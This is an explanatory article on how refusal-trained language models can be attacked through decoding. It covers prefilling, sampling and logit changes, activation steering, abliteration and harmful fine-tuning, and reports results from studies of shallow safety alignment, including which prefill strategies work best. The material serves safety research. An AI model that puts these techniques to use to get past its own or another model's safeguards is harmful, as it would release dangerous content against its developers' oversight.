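# Robustness of refusal training when an attacker controls how a language model generates text

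## What is refusal training, and what can the person running a model change?

Refusal training is fine-tuning that makes a large language model decline harmful requests. Fine-tuning is further training of a model that has already learned to predict text from a very large collection of documents. For refusal training, developers use example answers, preference data or reinforcement learning. Afterwards, a model asked for burglary instructions will usually answer with something like "I cannot help with that", though it retains most of what it learned about locks and windows. The training changes how likely each answer is, but that likelihood also depends on how the software around the model builds the answer, and whoever runs that software can change it.

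An input-side jailbreak tries to get past a model's refusal by changing only the prompt, for instance by wrapping the request in a story. A decoding-side attack instead changes how the model generates the answer and leaves the request as it is.

### How a model builds an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From the sequence so far it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and these scores are the logits. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), a methods paper on using language models to label data, gives it as

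$$p(t) = \frac{\exp(z_t/T)}{\sum_{t'} \exp(z_{t'}/T)}$$

where $z_t$ is the logit of token $t$ and $T$ is the temperature, a setting that flattens the distribution when it is high and sharpens it when it is low.

Changing the temperature or the logits can make a refusal less likely without changing the model's weights. Suppose a model can begin its answer to a harmful request with only two tokens: "I", which begins a refusal and has a logit of 5, and "Sure", which has a logit of 2. At a temperature of 1, "Sure" has a probability of about 5%. At a temperature of 2, its probability is about 18%. If someone instead keeps the temperature at 1 and subtracts 4 from the logit of "I", the probability of "Sure" rises to about 73%.

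Decoding is the procedure that picks tokens one by one from the model's probabilities. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, while sampling draws one at random in proportion to its probability. Many systems limit which tokens can be drawn. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add up to at least p. In the toy case at a temperature of 1, top-p sampling with p = 0.9 would keep only "I", so the model would never open with "Sure". In *Beyond Tokens*, a survey of decoding methods, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) count temperature among the most common controls and observe that people tend to find a good value by experiment.

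Once decoding has picked a token, the software appends it to the sequence and the model computes a new set of logits. The probability of a whole answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is therefore a product,

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

in which every token depends on the prompt and on all of the answer so far, written $y_{<t}$. Nothing in the formula records where $y_{<t}$ came from. Tokens that a person typed into the answer enter the calculation exactly as tokens that the model picked.

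A conversation reaches the model as one long sequence. The chat template converts a list of messages into that sequence and inserts control tokens that show who is speaking. According to Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, part of the documentation for a widely used library for running models, the template usually ends with a marker that opens the assistant's turn, and the model continues from there. A model that hasn't been trained on such a format just extends the text. For example, an untuned model may follow a question about the capital of France with similar questions about Germany and Italy, according to Lambert (2025) in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on this kind of training. The boundary between the user's turn and the model's is therefore a convention the model learns in training, and whoever assembles the sequence decides where to put it.

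### How developers train a model to refuse

Supervised fine-tuning is the simplest method. Developers collect harmful requests with refusals attached, mix them with ordinary requests and good answers, and train the model to imitate both. For each example the loss, the quantity that training reduces, is

$$-\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the model with weights $\theta$. The loss is large when the model gives a low probability to the next token of the example answer. Developers normally leave the prompt's tokens out of the sum, as Lambert explains, so the model learns to produce answers and not questions. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) the objective has two parts, with weight $\alpha$ on the refusals and $1-\alpha$ on the helpful answers. A larger $\alpha$ puts more emphasis on safety and may cost usefulness.

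A model can learn basic refusal even when refusals are a small share of its training examples. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) cites 2023 experiments by Bianchi and colleagues in which refusals made up about 5% of the training examples and the model then responded safely to about 95% of toxic prompts. Those were early models, and the figure is now dated. The same line of work found that too much safety tuning leads to over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, as *RISA* (2026) recounts.

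Preference optimisation replaces the single example with a comparison. For each prompt there is a preferred answer $y^+$ and a rejected one $y^-$, and for a harmful request the preferred answer is typically a refusal. One use of such pairs is to train a reward model, a separate model that gives each answer a score $r$. Its training assumes that the probability of an annotator preferring $y^+$ is $\sigma(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-))$, where $\sigma$ is the S-shaped logistic function, so only the difference between the scores counts. Direct Preference Optimization, or DPO, skips the reward model and trains the language model on the pairs directly, with the loss

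$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right)$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before this stage, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the loss ties the new model to it. The loss falls as training raises the refusal's probability relative to the rejected answer's, compared with the same ratio in the frozen copy.

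In reinforcement learning the model writes its own answers during training. A reward model or a fixed rule scores each one, and the training makes the tokens of high-scoring answers more likely. The usual objective is to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\,[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The second term, the KL divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of the reference model, and it keeps training from changing the model too much in order to raise the reward. The reward normally applies to the whole answer. OpenAI's InstructGPT set the standard order in 2022: supervised examples, then a reward model, then reinforcement learning. Leading models in 2026 go through many more rounds, according to Lambert, and their developers do not publish the full recipes.

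The reward used in training has also changed. Classic refusal training sorts requests into acceptable and unacceptable, and rewards the model for declining all the unacceptable ones. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes a reward based on the model's answer instead. It penalises unsafe content in proportion to its severity and gives credit for help, including indirect help such as a safer alternative. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-5, which had this training, was safer on dual-use prompts than the earlier o3. A model trained this way may handle a harmful request safely without refusing it, so a count of refusals can miss safe responses.

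In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) found that the internal computation behind refusal depended on the training method as well as the data. They trained three models of eight or nine billion parameters with supervised examples, with examples that include reasoning about safety, and with preference optimisation. No method produced refusal that was at once spread over many components, harmless to general ability and still correctable with small edits.

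However, the standard objectives give the model little practice at refusing after it has started a harmful answer. Human-written example responses refuse from the first words, and a model that has learned to do the same rarely starts any other way during reinforcement learning, so the reward has little else to penalize. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) connect this to "shallow safety alignment", their term for safety training that mainly changes the first few output tokens.

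### Points of intervention, from the prompt to the weights

Anyone who can use a model can write its prompt, but writing the start of its answer takes a little more control. Prefilling means writing the first tokens of the model's answer so that it continues from them. In *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026) formalize this as an attacker fixing the first $k$ tokens as $\hat{y}_{1:k}$, after which the model draws the next one from $P(\cdot \mid x, \hat{y}_{1:k})$. If the attacker writes "Sure, here is", the model can refuse only by breaking off an answer that has begun to comply. Prefilling also has ordinary uses. In an example from Hugging Face, a developer writes the opening characters of a record in JSON, a structured data format, and the model fills in the rest.

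Sampling settings change how each token is drawn but leave the logits as they are. Anyone who can repeat the draw many times gets many chances at an unlikely opening. Logit manipulation changes the scores of tokens during generation, as in the toy case where a subtraction made "Sure" the most likely token. Forced decoding fixes the tokens at chosen positions, regardless of their scores. Prefilling is forced decoding at the first positions of the response.

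The remaining interventions change the model's activations or its weights. Activations are the intermediate numbers that a model computes on the way from tokens to logits, and a person running the model can add to or subtract from them while it generates text. Some attacks remove a refusal direction, a direction in the activations whose removal makes the model stop refusing. Changes to the weights are permanent. They include further fine-tuning on harmful examples and abliteration, which removes the refusal direction from the weights. Abliteration requires access to the weights, but fine-tuning sometimes doesn't, because some companies let customers fine-tune a hosted model on their own examples without seeing its weights.

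Access to these controls depends on whether someone uses a chat product, uses an API (an interface that lets a program send requests to a hosted model) or holds the model's weights.

| Point of intervention | User of a chat product | User of an API | Holder of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt text | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Start of the answer | No | On some services | Yes |
| Sampling settings | Usually no | On many services | Yes |
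| Logits | No | On some services, in part | Yes |
| Activations | No | No | Yes |
| Weights | No | On some services, by fine-tuning only | Yes |

White-box access means access to a model's weights, activations and decoding, and researchers often classify every decoding-side attack as white-box. For instance, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses Against Large Language Models*, place attacks on token choice and sampling settings among the white-box methods. Prefilling is usually done with white-box access but doesn't require it, because the attacker only has to put text at the start of the model's response and doesn't need to see the weights. Struppek and colleagues note that several providers support prefilling through their APIs, and Qi and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that Anthropic offered it for Claude at the time. A customer who used it had only black-box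 access, which *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines as the ability to send queries and observe outputs without inspecting the model's internals.

### Why open weights raise the stakes

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run, so every entry in the last column of the table is "Yes" for anyone with suitable hardware. A company that hosts a closed model can also defend it by filtering requests and answers with separate classifiers, watching for patterns of misuse, closing accounts or withdrawing the model. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) notes that none of these defences works once the developer releases the weights, because people can copy, modify and redistribute the model out of the developer's sight. A developer may ship a filter with the weights, but anyone running the model locally can switch it off. For this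 reason, *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025), a set of tools for measuring how dangerous a model becomes without its safeguards, treats input and output controls as unavailable for open-weight models.

The remaining safeguards are those the developer built into the weights. Unless the model lacks the dangerous knowledge, trained refusal is the main barrier. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that this too is easier to remove when the attacker has the weights. The report adds that many users will have neither the skill nor the motive to remove it, and that its concern is with highly motivated attackers. It also warns that attackers may use an open-weight model to find flaws that a similar closed model shares.

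How much this matters depends on what open models can do. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the most capable open-weight models had trailed the closed frontier by an average of four months since January. The average gap on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The gap can be larger in the areas that worry safety researchers most. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the best open-weight model on an index of cyber capabilities was six to seven months behind closed models in October 2026. On either figure, a harmful capability that first appears behind a company's filters is likely to be available without them in well under a year.

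### How researchers score an attack

The standard measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer under attack, as scored by a stated judge. The judge is nearly always another language model, since people cannot read tens of thousands of answers. Qi and colleagues used GPT-4 as the judge. They used the term ASR only for tests with an attack, and called the same share without an attack the harmfulness rate. Struppek and colleagues used two guard models, which are language models that classify text as safe or harmful. One rated how much each answer would help with the harmful activity, from 0 to 5, and the other gave a yes-or-no verdict. Their main results count an attack as successful only if the first model's rating is at least 4 and the second model agrees. Neither judge saw the prefilled text, which guards against crediting the attacker's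 own words to the model. The judges made some errors, and nobody checked whether the harmful answers were factually correct.

An ASR also depends on the attack budget, the number of attempts or configurations an attacker may use on each request. Struppek and colleagues used 23 prefilling strategies with five variants each, or 115 attempts per request. They report both the success rate of the best single strategy and the share of requests on which any attempt succeeded. The second rate can be much higher. If a model gives a harmful answer to some request once in fifty independent tries, five tries will obtain one about 10% of the time and 115 tries about 90% of the time. They therefore also sent each request 115 times without prefilling, to separate the effect of the prefill from the effect of repeated attempts.

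Five sets of harmful requests recur in this research:

- AdvBench is a 2023 list of harmful instructions that Zou and colleagues published with an early attack that appends an optimised string to the prompt.
- HEx-PHI has 330 requests in 11 categories of harmful use.
- HarmBench is a 2024 benchmark that pairs harmful requests with a classifier of its own, so that different teams can score attacks in the same way.
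- StrongREJECT has 313 requests, on subjects from disinformation and hate to illegal goods and violence.
- ClearHarm has 179 requests that are harmful on any reading, most of them about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

A refusal rate measured on one set of requests does not apply to another. A model may reasonably answer some borderline requests in a broad set, and a strict judge will count those answers as failures. This is much less likely with ClearHarm, because few of its requests are borderline.

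## Why does refusal depend so much on the first few tokens?

A model can refuse nearly every harmful request in an ordinary test and still answer most of them if someone else writes the first few words of each answer. Qi and colleagues attribute this to refusal training acting mainly on the opening of the answer. The probability of an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so training can make a harmful answer very unlikely by lowering the probability of its opening alone. In their extreme case, the first harmful token has a probability of 0, and the rest of the answer has a probability of 1 once that token is present. The model would never produce this answer on its own, but it would complete the answer for anyone who supplied the first token.

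Less extreme numbers work the same way. Suppose a harmful opening has a probability of 0.001, and its harmful continuation has a probability of 0.9 once the opening is in place. The probability of the whole answer is

$$0.001 \times 0.9 = 0.0009$$

or about one in 1,100. If an attacker writes the opening, the first factor drops out and the probability is 0.9. Now take a second model, for which training has also pushed the continuation down to 0.05. Its harmful answer has a probability of 0.00005 without prefilling and 0.05 with it.

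An ordinary test would barely distinguish the two models. On 330 such requests, the size of HEx-PHI, the first model would have about a 74% chance of giving no harmful answers, and the second about a 98% chance. If an attacker supplied the opening of each answer, the first would give about 297 harmful answers and the second about 17. Repeated sampling would also distinguish them, since a thousand draws on one request would have about a 59% chance of producing at least one harmful answer from the first model and about a 5% chance from the second.

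Qi and colleagues say the first model has shallow safety alignment, whereas a model that can recover after a harmful start has deep safety alignment. They argue that shallow alignment also helps explain some attacks that don't directly alter the answer. For example, attackers who append an optimised string to the prompt commonly search for one that makes an affirmative opening likely, and the model then continues from that opening.

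### Evidence from Llama 2 and Gemma

The original evidence comes from Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, two open-weight models from before 2025 that their developers have since replaced. Qi and colleagues compared the chat version of each model, which has had refusal training, with the base version, which has only learned to predict text.

The chat models' refusals nearly always opened with the same few words. On HEx-PHI, Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and Gemma's chat version began 96.7% with "I am unable".

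Openings like these were enough to make the base models look safe. Without a prefill, the Llama base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests and the Gemma base model to 85.4%. Prefilling "I apologize, but I cannot" reduced the rates to 2.1% and 1.0%. Even the least effective of the five openings tested reduced them to 16.4% and 14.1%. In ordinary text, a sentence that starts by declining seldom goes on to give instructions, and the base models had presumably learned this pattern before any refusal training. A developer could therefore get a model to pass a refusal test by teaching it little more than a few opening words.

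That experiment shows that the shortcut exists. To find out whether the training of Llama and Gemma had taken it, Qi and colleagues measured how far each chat model had moved from its base model at every position in an answer. Their measure was the KL divergence, which for two probability distributions $P$ and $Q$ over the vocabulary is

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_{v} P(v) \log \frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}$$

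The divergence of $P$ from $Q$ is zero when the distributions are identical, and it grows when $P$ gives high probability to tokens that are improbable under $Q$. Suppose the only possible tokens are "Sure" and "I". At the first position, the base model gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, while the chat model gives them 0.05 and 0.95. The divergence of the chat model from the base model is then about 2.0. If the base model's probabilities at the twentieth position are 0.88 and 0.12 and the chat model's are 0.90 and 0.10, the divergence there is about 0.002.

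Both models had to read the same harmful text, so the researchers used a jailbroken version of GPT-3.5 Turbo to write harmful answers to the 330 requests. At each position $k$ they gave both models the request and the answer up to that point, and computed

$$D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{chat}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k}) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k})\big)$$

In both families, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than over later ones. After several tokens of a harmful answer, the chat model's predictions had moved back towards those of a model with no refusal training.

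Chat fine-tuning teaches a model format and style as well as safety, so not every difference between a chat model and its base model concerns refusal. *Weak-to-Strong Jailbreaking on Large Language Models* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) mostly avoids this problem by comparing Llama-2-7B-Chat with a copy fine-tuned on harmful questions and answers until it answered over 95% of malicious questions. Both models had been through the same chat training, so the differences between them mostly concern refusal. Across 500 samples, the divergence between the two models again fell as the answer went on.

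Zhao and colleagues also found that the safe and unsafe models shared more than half of their ten most probable tokens, and that the overlap rose as the text grew longer. The next word of a harmful answer is therefore often among the safe model's top candidates, even when it isn't the first choice. Some of this overlap would appear between any two competent models, because grammar and topic narrow the options as a text gets longer.

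The behaviour of the chat models matched these measurements. Qi and colleagues prefilled the first tokens of the harmful answers and let the model continue. Without prefilled tokens, the rate of harmful answers was close to zero. For Llama-2-7B-Chat it then rose as follows:

| Harmful tokens supplied | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 42.1% |
| 10 | 51.5% |
| 20 | 56.1% |
| 40 | 57.0% |

The first five tokens account for most of the rise. But even after 40 harmful tokens, the model avoided a harmful answer 43% of the time. Its refusal training had some effect beyond the opening, so refusal training can be shallow to different degrees.

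Fine-tuning attacks gave further evidence that refusal depends heavily on the first few tokens. Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful requests with harmful answers, and tested it after every few weight updates. The attack success rate rose from 1.5% before training to 22.4% after two updates, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. The loss and gradients were largest at the first few tokens of the answers, where the model's probabilities also changed most.

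To check whether the change in the early tokens was responsible, they repeated the harmful fine-tuning with a penalty on moving away from the original model, strong for the first five tokens and weak for the rest. The attack success rate afterwards was 4.6%, compared with 88.9% for ordinary fine-tuning. Keeping the opening close to the original model's preserved most of the refusals, as expected if most of the safety behaviour depends on the opening.

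### Why training concentrates on the opening

Supervised training and reinforcement learning leave this gap because neither normally includes answers that have already gone wrong. If a harmful opening has a probability of 0.001, the model produces it about once in a thousand answers during reinforcement learning, so a low reward can rarely discourage what comes next, and this happens even less often as training makes the opening less likely. Adding the missing examples helps. When Qi and colleagues trained on safety recovery examples, in which the model refuses after a harmful answer has begun, the divergence from the base model rose at later positions too.

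Preference optimisation is a partial exception, since the rejected answer in a pair may be a complete harmful text. But the DPO loss depends only on the probability of each answer as a whole. Dividing the probability of the first harmful token by 1,000 therefore lowers the loss as much as dividing the probabilities of three later tokens by 10 each, even though it leaves the rest of the harmful answer just as likely once that first token has been generated.

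Several later papers try to explain why training tends to change the opening of a response and not the rest. Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, start from a model's tendency to continue a text the way it began, which they call autoregressive consistency. Training on a supervised example pushes up the logit of each correct token with a gradient of size $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model already gives that token. If the first token of a refusal has a probability of 0.02, the gradient is 0.98. Further into the refusal, where the base model might already give the next token a probability of 0.98, the gradient is only 0.02. The model may therefore learn from a refusal hundreds of tokens long mainly through its first few tokens.

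Lyu and colleagues prove this for both supervised training and DPO. They assume that, beyond some position, the base model gives each next token of the training answers a probability above $1-\epsilon$. The gradients from those positions are then at most on the order of $\sqrt{\epsilon}$, and under further conditions on the size of the training steps, gradient descent leaves the probabilities at those positions close to those of the base model.

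Real models satisfy the assumption only loosely. For 256 harmful requests, Lyu and colleagues measured the probability that the base versions of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B gave to each successive token of a refusal and of a harmful answer. The probabilities rose sharply after the first positions for both kinds of answer but settled nearer 0.5 than 1. Lyu and colleagues treat this as support for a weaker version of their assumption, since ordinary prose offers many ways to say the same thing. But at a probability of 0.5, the theorem's limit on the gradient is so loose that any model would meet it. The proof gives a good reason to expect shallow training but doesn't predict how shallow it will be.

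*Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?* (Young, 2026) proves that the gradient concentrates on the positions that decide whether an answer is harmful, and vanishes beyond them. This makes intuitive sense for reinforcement learning. If the first ten tokens already settle that an answer will be harmful, every way of finishing it earns the same low reward, so the model has no reason to prefer one next token over another. It would also follow that shallow alignment partly sustains itself, because a model gets a training signal midway through a harmful answer only if it sometimes turns back there.

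The preference data may also contribute. *Shallow Preference Signals* trained reward models and DPO models on preference datasets with answers truncated at various points, and concluded that the signal separating preferred answers from rejected ones often lies in the early tokens. The paper is about preferences in general, but a reward model that scores answers mostly by their opening would be poorly suited to training a model to refuse partway through an answer.

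Bach, Nguyen and colleagues also argue, in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025, in the proceedings of AAAI 2026), that the training signal weakens as the answer goes on, because early tokens affect every prediction after them while late tokens affect few. They mostly measured the models' probabilities, not the gradients, so they tested this explanation only indirectly.

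Bach and colleagues' main indicator is the number of "base-favored tokens", tokens to which the base model gives a higher probability than the chat model does. In harmful contexts they counted about 45 at the first positions and 35 from the fifteenth position on, compared with 30 and 25 in harmless contexts. They interpret the late counts as a sign of unfinished safety training, but the counts alone are weak evidence for that. Any two different distributions will have some tokens that the first favors, and the most frequent ones here were punctuation and formatting. The base model also came from Llama 3.1 and the chat model from Llama 3, so some of the differences may be unrelated to refusal.

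An intervention in the same paper is more convincing. At each step of generation, Bach and colleagues lowered the logits of tokens that the base model favoured more than the fine-tuned model did, in proportion to the gap between the two models. This exaggerates the changes from fine-tuning. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it reduced the attack success rate with four prefilled tokens from 47.5% to 0.2%, and most general benchmark scores changed by less than two points.

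This result qualifies the claim that alignment is shallow. If fine-tuning had changed nothing after the fourth token, there would have been no difference to exaggerate. Fine-tuning apparently left the model with some preference for a safe answer at later positions, but one too weak to outweigh the influence of the prefilled text. The correction is useful here mainly as a diagnosis, because an attacker who controls decoding can leave it out.

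### Where refusal breaks under prefilling

A model might comply after a prefill because it fails to detect that the request is harmful, or it might detect the harm and comply anyway. A result from Bach and colleagues points to the second possibility. Qwen3-8B, a 2025 model that can reason in text before it answers, explicitly discussed safety in 145 of 384 answers to prefilled harmful requests, but 136 of those 145 were still harmful.

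In the July 2026 preprint *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, Kwon looked for the answer in the activations of four chat models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters. Prefilling the response with "Sure, here is" cut refusals to 5% or less in every model, including a drop from 100% to 3% in Qwen2.5-1.5B. Kwon counted refusals by matching set phrases, which can mistake an evasive answer for a harmful one. However, in a check of 50 answers from Qwen2.5-1.5B, 45 of the 48 non-refusals contained harmful material.

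Kwon then trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations, to tell harmful requests from harmless ones at the last token of the prompt. It separated them almost perfectly. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the average harm score was 0.975 for requests the model answered under attack and 0.966 for harmful requests it refused without a prefill. The prefill cannot have lowered these scores, because it comes after the prompt and a token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it. The experiment still shows that the model had a strong internal signal of harm for requests it went on to answer.

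Kwon then located the failure more precisely by adding the harm signal back into the activations at different positions in the answer, within a window covering the prefill and the next 18 tokens.

| Where the signal was added | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|
| Whole window | 41% |
| First half | 42% |
| Second half, at double strength | 6% |
| Onset of the answer only | 9% |

The "first half" in the preprint's title refers to the first half of the window, which is roughly the first dozen tokens (the prefill and about seven more), not half of a full answer. Of these, the prefilled tokens mattered most. Adding the signal only to the tokens the model generated itself restored at most 3% of refusals. Random changes of the same size also restored some refusals, and Kwon estimates that their effect was a third to a half as large as the raw effect.

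A broader intervention worked better. Kwon averaged the difference between the model's activations when it refuses and when it complies after a prefill, then added this average difference over the first half of the window. Refusals on new requests rose from almost none to 74%, while a random change of equal size restored none. On Phi-3-mini, the same procedure gave 69%, compared with 2% for the random change. These results confirm that the decision to refuse depends on the early part of the answer, but they revise the idea that it depends on a single opening token.

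The prefill could work by switching off a safety mechanism, or simply because models continue the text they are given. Kwon tested this by blocking parts of the model's attention, the operation that lets it use earlier tokens when processing a later one. Blocking attention from the early generated tokens to the prefill raised refusals in Qwen2.5-1.5B from 3% to 24% and cut the share of answers with harmful content from 51% to 18%. Removing the same amount of attention to other parts of the prompt had almost no effect.

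The same intervention also worked on base models, which have had no refusal training. Harmful content fell from 64% to 25% in the 1.5-billion-parameter base model and from 68% to 30% in the 7-billion-parameter one. Most of the prefill's effect therefore seems to come from the model's ordinary tendency to continue text. Refusal training adds a small effect. When Kwon weakened the prefill's influence, the chat model moved about eight times as much of the freed probability to refusal words as the base model did.

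This agrees with the theory of autoregressive consistency, which also helps explain another finding. When Lyu and colleagues inserted short pieces of harmful text well into a refusal, chat models from the Llama 2 and Gemma 2 families often continued with the harmful text. This is compatible with Kwon's result that the later part of the window hardly matters, because Kwon was trying to bring back a refusal in an answer that had already begun to comply, while Lyu and colleagues introduced new harmful text into a refusal. In both cases the model tends to continue from the text already there. A safe opening makes a harmful answer unlikely to start, but it doesn't guarantee that the rest of the answer will be safe, so training a model to refuse for longer at the beginning would address only part of the problem.

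### How well the findings carry over to newer and larger models

The pattern continued after Llama 2. On Llama-3.1-8B, Bach and colleagues measured a KL divergence between the chat and base models of about 1.8 at the start of the answer and about 0.5 later. They also prefilled a full affirmative sentence for each of 384 AdvBench requests and had people score the answers. The attack success rate was 23.0% for Llama-2-7B-Chat, the oldest of these small models, and much higher for the newer ones: 85.9% for Qwen2.5-7B, 90.1% for Llama-3.1-8B and 96.1% for Qwen3-8B.

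The low figure for Llama 2 depends partly on the text of the prefill. Qi and colleagues measured an ASR of 42% to 57% on the same model when they prefilled words from actual harmful answers, though their requests and judge were also different. An affirmative sentence constrains what the model writes next less than the first lines of a harmful answer do. Kwon found a related effect in the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. Restoring the harm signal reversed the effect of a one-word prefill 86% of the time, but that of a long, specific prefill at most 12% of the time.

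There is less evidence about the effect of model size. In Kwon's tests of larger models, prefilling cut refusals from 98% to 24% in Qwen2.5-7B and from 100% to 15% in Phi-3-medium, which has 14 billion parameters. Both kept more of their refusals than the smaller models in the study. The finding about attention and ordinary continuation held in the 7-billion-parameter base model, but in the chat version of that model, blocking attention to the prefill did not clearly restore refusals. Kwon ran the full set of internal experiments on only two models, the larger of which has 3.8 billion parameters, and tested no frontier models. The 2026 study by Struppek and colleagues covers prefilling in 50 models, but success rates alone are not enough to determine whether the same mechanism is at work in each.

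Only the developers of a closed model can make the position-by-position comparison, because it requires both the base model and its full probabilities. Of the findings, the uniform openings probably carry over least to closed models. Safe-completion training, which GPT-5 received, rewards a model for offering a safer alternative and puts less pressure on it to begin every such answer with the same few words. That would make its refusals harder to recognise by their first tokens, but it would not by itself teach the model to stop once a harmful answer has begun.

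## How well do models refuse when the start of the answer is written for them?

Refusal training has its largest effect on the start of an answer, which prefilling lets an attacker write. Once the attacker has fixed the first $k$ tokens as $\hat{y}_{1:k}$, the model generates text only from token $k+1$ on, so it can refuse only by abandoning the answer the attacker began.

### A test of 50 open-weight models

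Struppek and colleagues at the non-profit research institute FAR.AI ran the largest study of whether models still refuse after the start of an answer is written for them. They published it in February 2026, and it later appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML. They tested 50 open-weight models from Alibaba, DeepSeek, Meta, Moonshot AI, OpenAI and Z.ai, mainly on the 179 requests in ClearHarm.

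An abliterated copy of Google's Gemma 3 27B wrote the prefills for 20 of the study's 23 strategies from a short instruction and one example. A simple program made the other three by garbling text the model had already written. An attacker could therefore produce the whole set without skill at writing jailbreaks and without modifying the target model.

The study has two measures of success. Let $S(r,a)$ be 1 if any of the five variants of strategy $a$ obtains a harmful answer to request $r$, and 0 otherwise. For a set of requests $R$,

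$$\text{ASR}_{\text{best}} = \max_a \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{r \in R} S(r,a), \qquad \text{ASR}_{\text{any}} = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{r \in R} \max_a S(r,a)$$

The best-strategy rate is the success rate of an attacker who uses the same strategy on every request, choosing the one that works best on that model. The any-strategy rate is the success rate of an attacker who tries every strategy on each request. If two strategies each work on half of the requests, and never on the same ones, the best-strategy rate is 50% and the any-strategy rate is 100%.

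The baseline without prefilling has the same structure. Struppek and colleagues divided the 115 answers to each request into 23 groups of five and treated each group as a strategy. The table gives the results for six large models, counting only answers that both judges found harmful.

| Model | No prefill, best group of five | No prefill, any of 115 tries | Best strategy | Any strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
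| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025 version) | 53.6% | 83.2% | 96.1% | 99.4% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 7.8% | 8.9% | 91.6% | 100% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, reasoning skipped | 14.5% | 29.6% | 90.5% | 100% |
| Qwen3-Next Instruct | 5.6% | 7.3% | 87.2% | 97.2% |
| GLM-4.7 | 15.6% | 16.2% | 73.7% | 96.1% |
| Qwen3-Next Thinking | 0.6% | 0.6% | 32.4% | 75.4% |

For five of the six models, at least one prefill worked on 96% or more of the requests. The same number of attempts without prefilling worked on far fewer requests for every model except DeepSeek-R1, so repeated attempts don't explain this.

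An ordinary refusal test can reveal little about how a model behaves with prefilling. The largest version of Qwen3-2507 Instruct, with 235 billion parameters, gave a harmful answer to one of the 179 requests in 115 tries per request without prefilling, but to 173 of them with prefilling.

Larger models were no safer under prefilling, although some were safer without it. On StrongREJECT, the broader set of requests, the smallest Llama 3 chat model (1 billion parameters) gave harmful answers to 83.7% of requests within 115 tries without prefilling, compared with 29.1% for the largest (405 billion). With prefilling, the rates were nearly equal, at 93.0% and 90.7%.

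Larger models did worse in one family, the reasoning versions of Qwen3-2507, where the any-strategy rate on ClearHarm rose from 69.8% at 4 billion parameters to 77.7% at 30 billion and 84.4% at 235 billion. Struppek and colleagues suggest that training data and alignment method matter more than parameter count. They add that architecture may also matter, but their study has too few comparisons to settle that.

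### What kind of opening works

A generic phrase of agreement was one of the weakest strategies, with an average success rate of 19.6% over the six models in the table. The average rose to 47.1% when the phrase also named the subject of the request.

The three most effective strategies averaged between 67% and 74%. They either made the opening look authoritative, with an imitated system message or an invented citation, or began the requested instructions. Strategies that disrupted the text, for instance by reversing words or scattering symbols, mostly failed. These results fit the account that a model continues a prefilled opening as it would any other text, because an opening about the subject of the request makes a harmful continuation more natural than a bare "Sure" does, while garbled text gives the model little to continue.

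No single strategy was best for every model. Switching to another language, for example, worked well on GPT-OSS and Kimi-K2-Thinking but not in general. Different prefills also succeeded on different requests. On GLM-4.7, the best strategy worked on 73.7% of requests, while at least one of the 23 strategies worked on 96.1%. A test with one fixed opening can therefore make a model look much more robust than it is. Because generic agreement had a low average success rate, training a model to recover from "Sure, here is" covers one of the easier cases.

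### Models that reason before they answer

Reasoning models write a chain of thought before their final answer, and special markers separate the two. An attacker can prefill the start of the reasoning, or skip the reasoning and prefill the final answer. Struppek and colleagues tried both and found that the results differed sharply between models.

OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B was the most resistant large model when the prefill was at the start of its reasoning. The best single strategy worked on 17.3% of the ClearHarm requests, and at least one strategy worked on 25.1%. In most cases the model briefly wrote that the request was not allowed and then refused. Results were similar for the smaller GPT-OSS-20B, where at least one strategy worked on 25.7% of requests.

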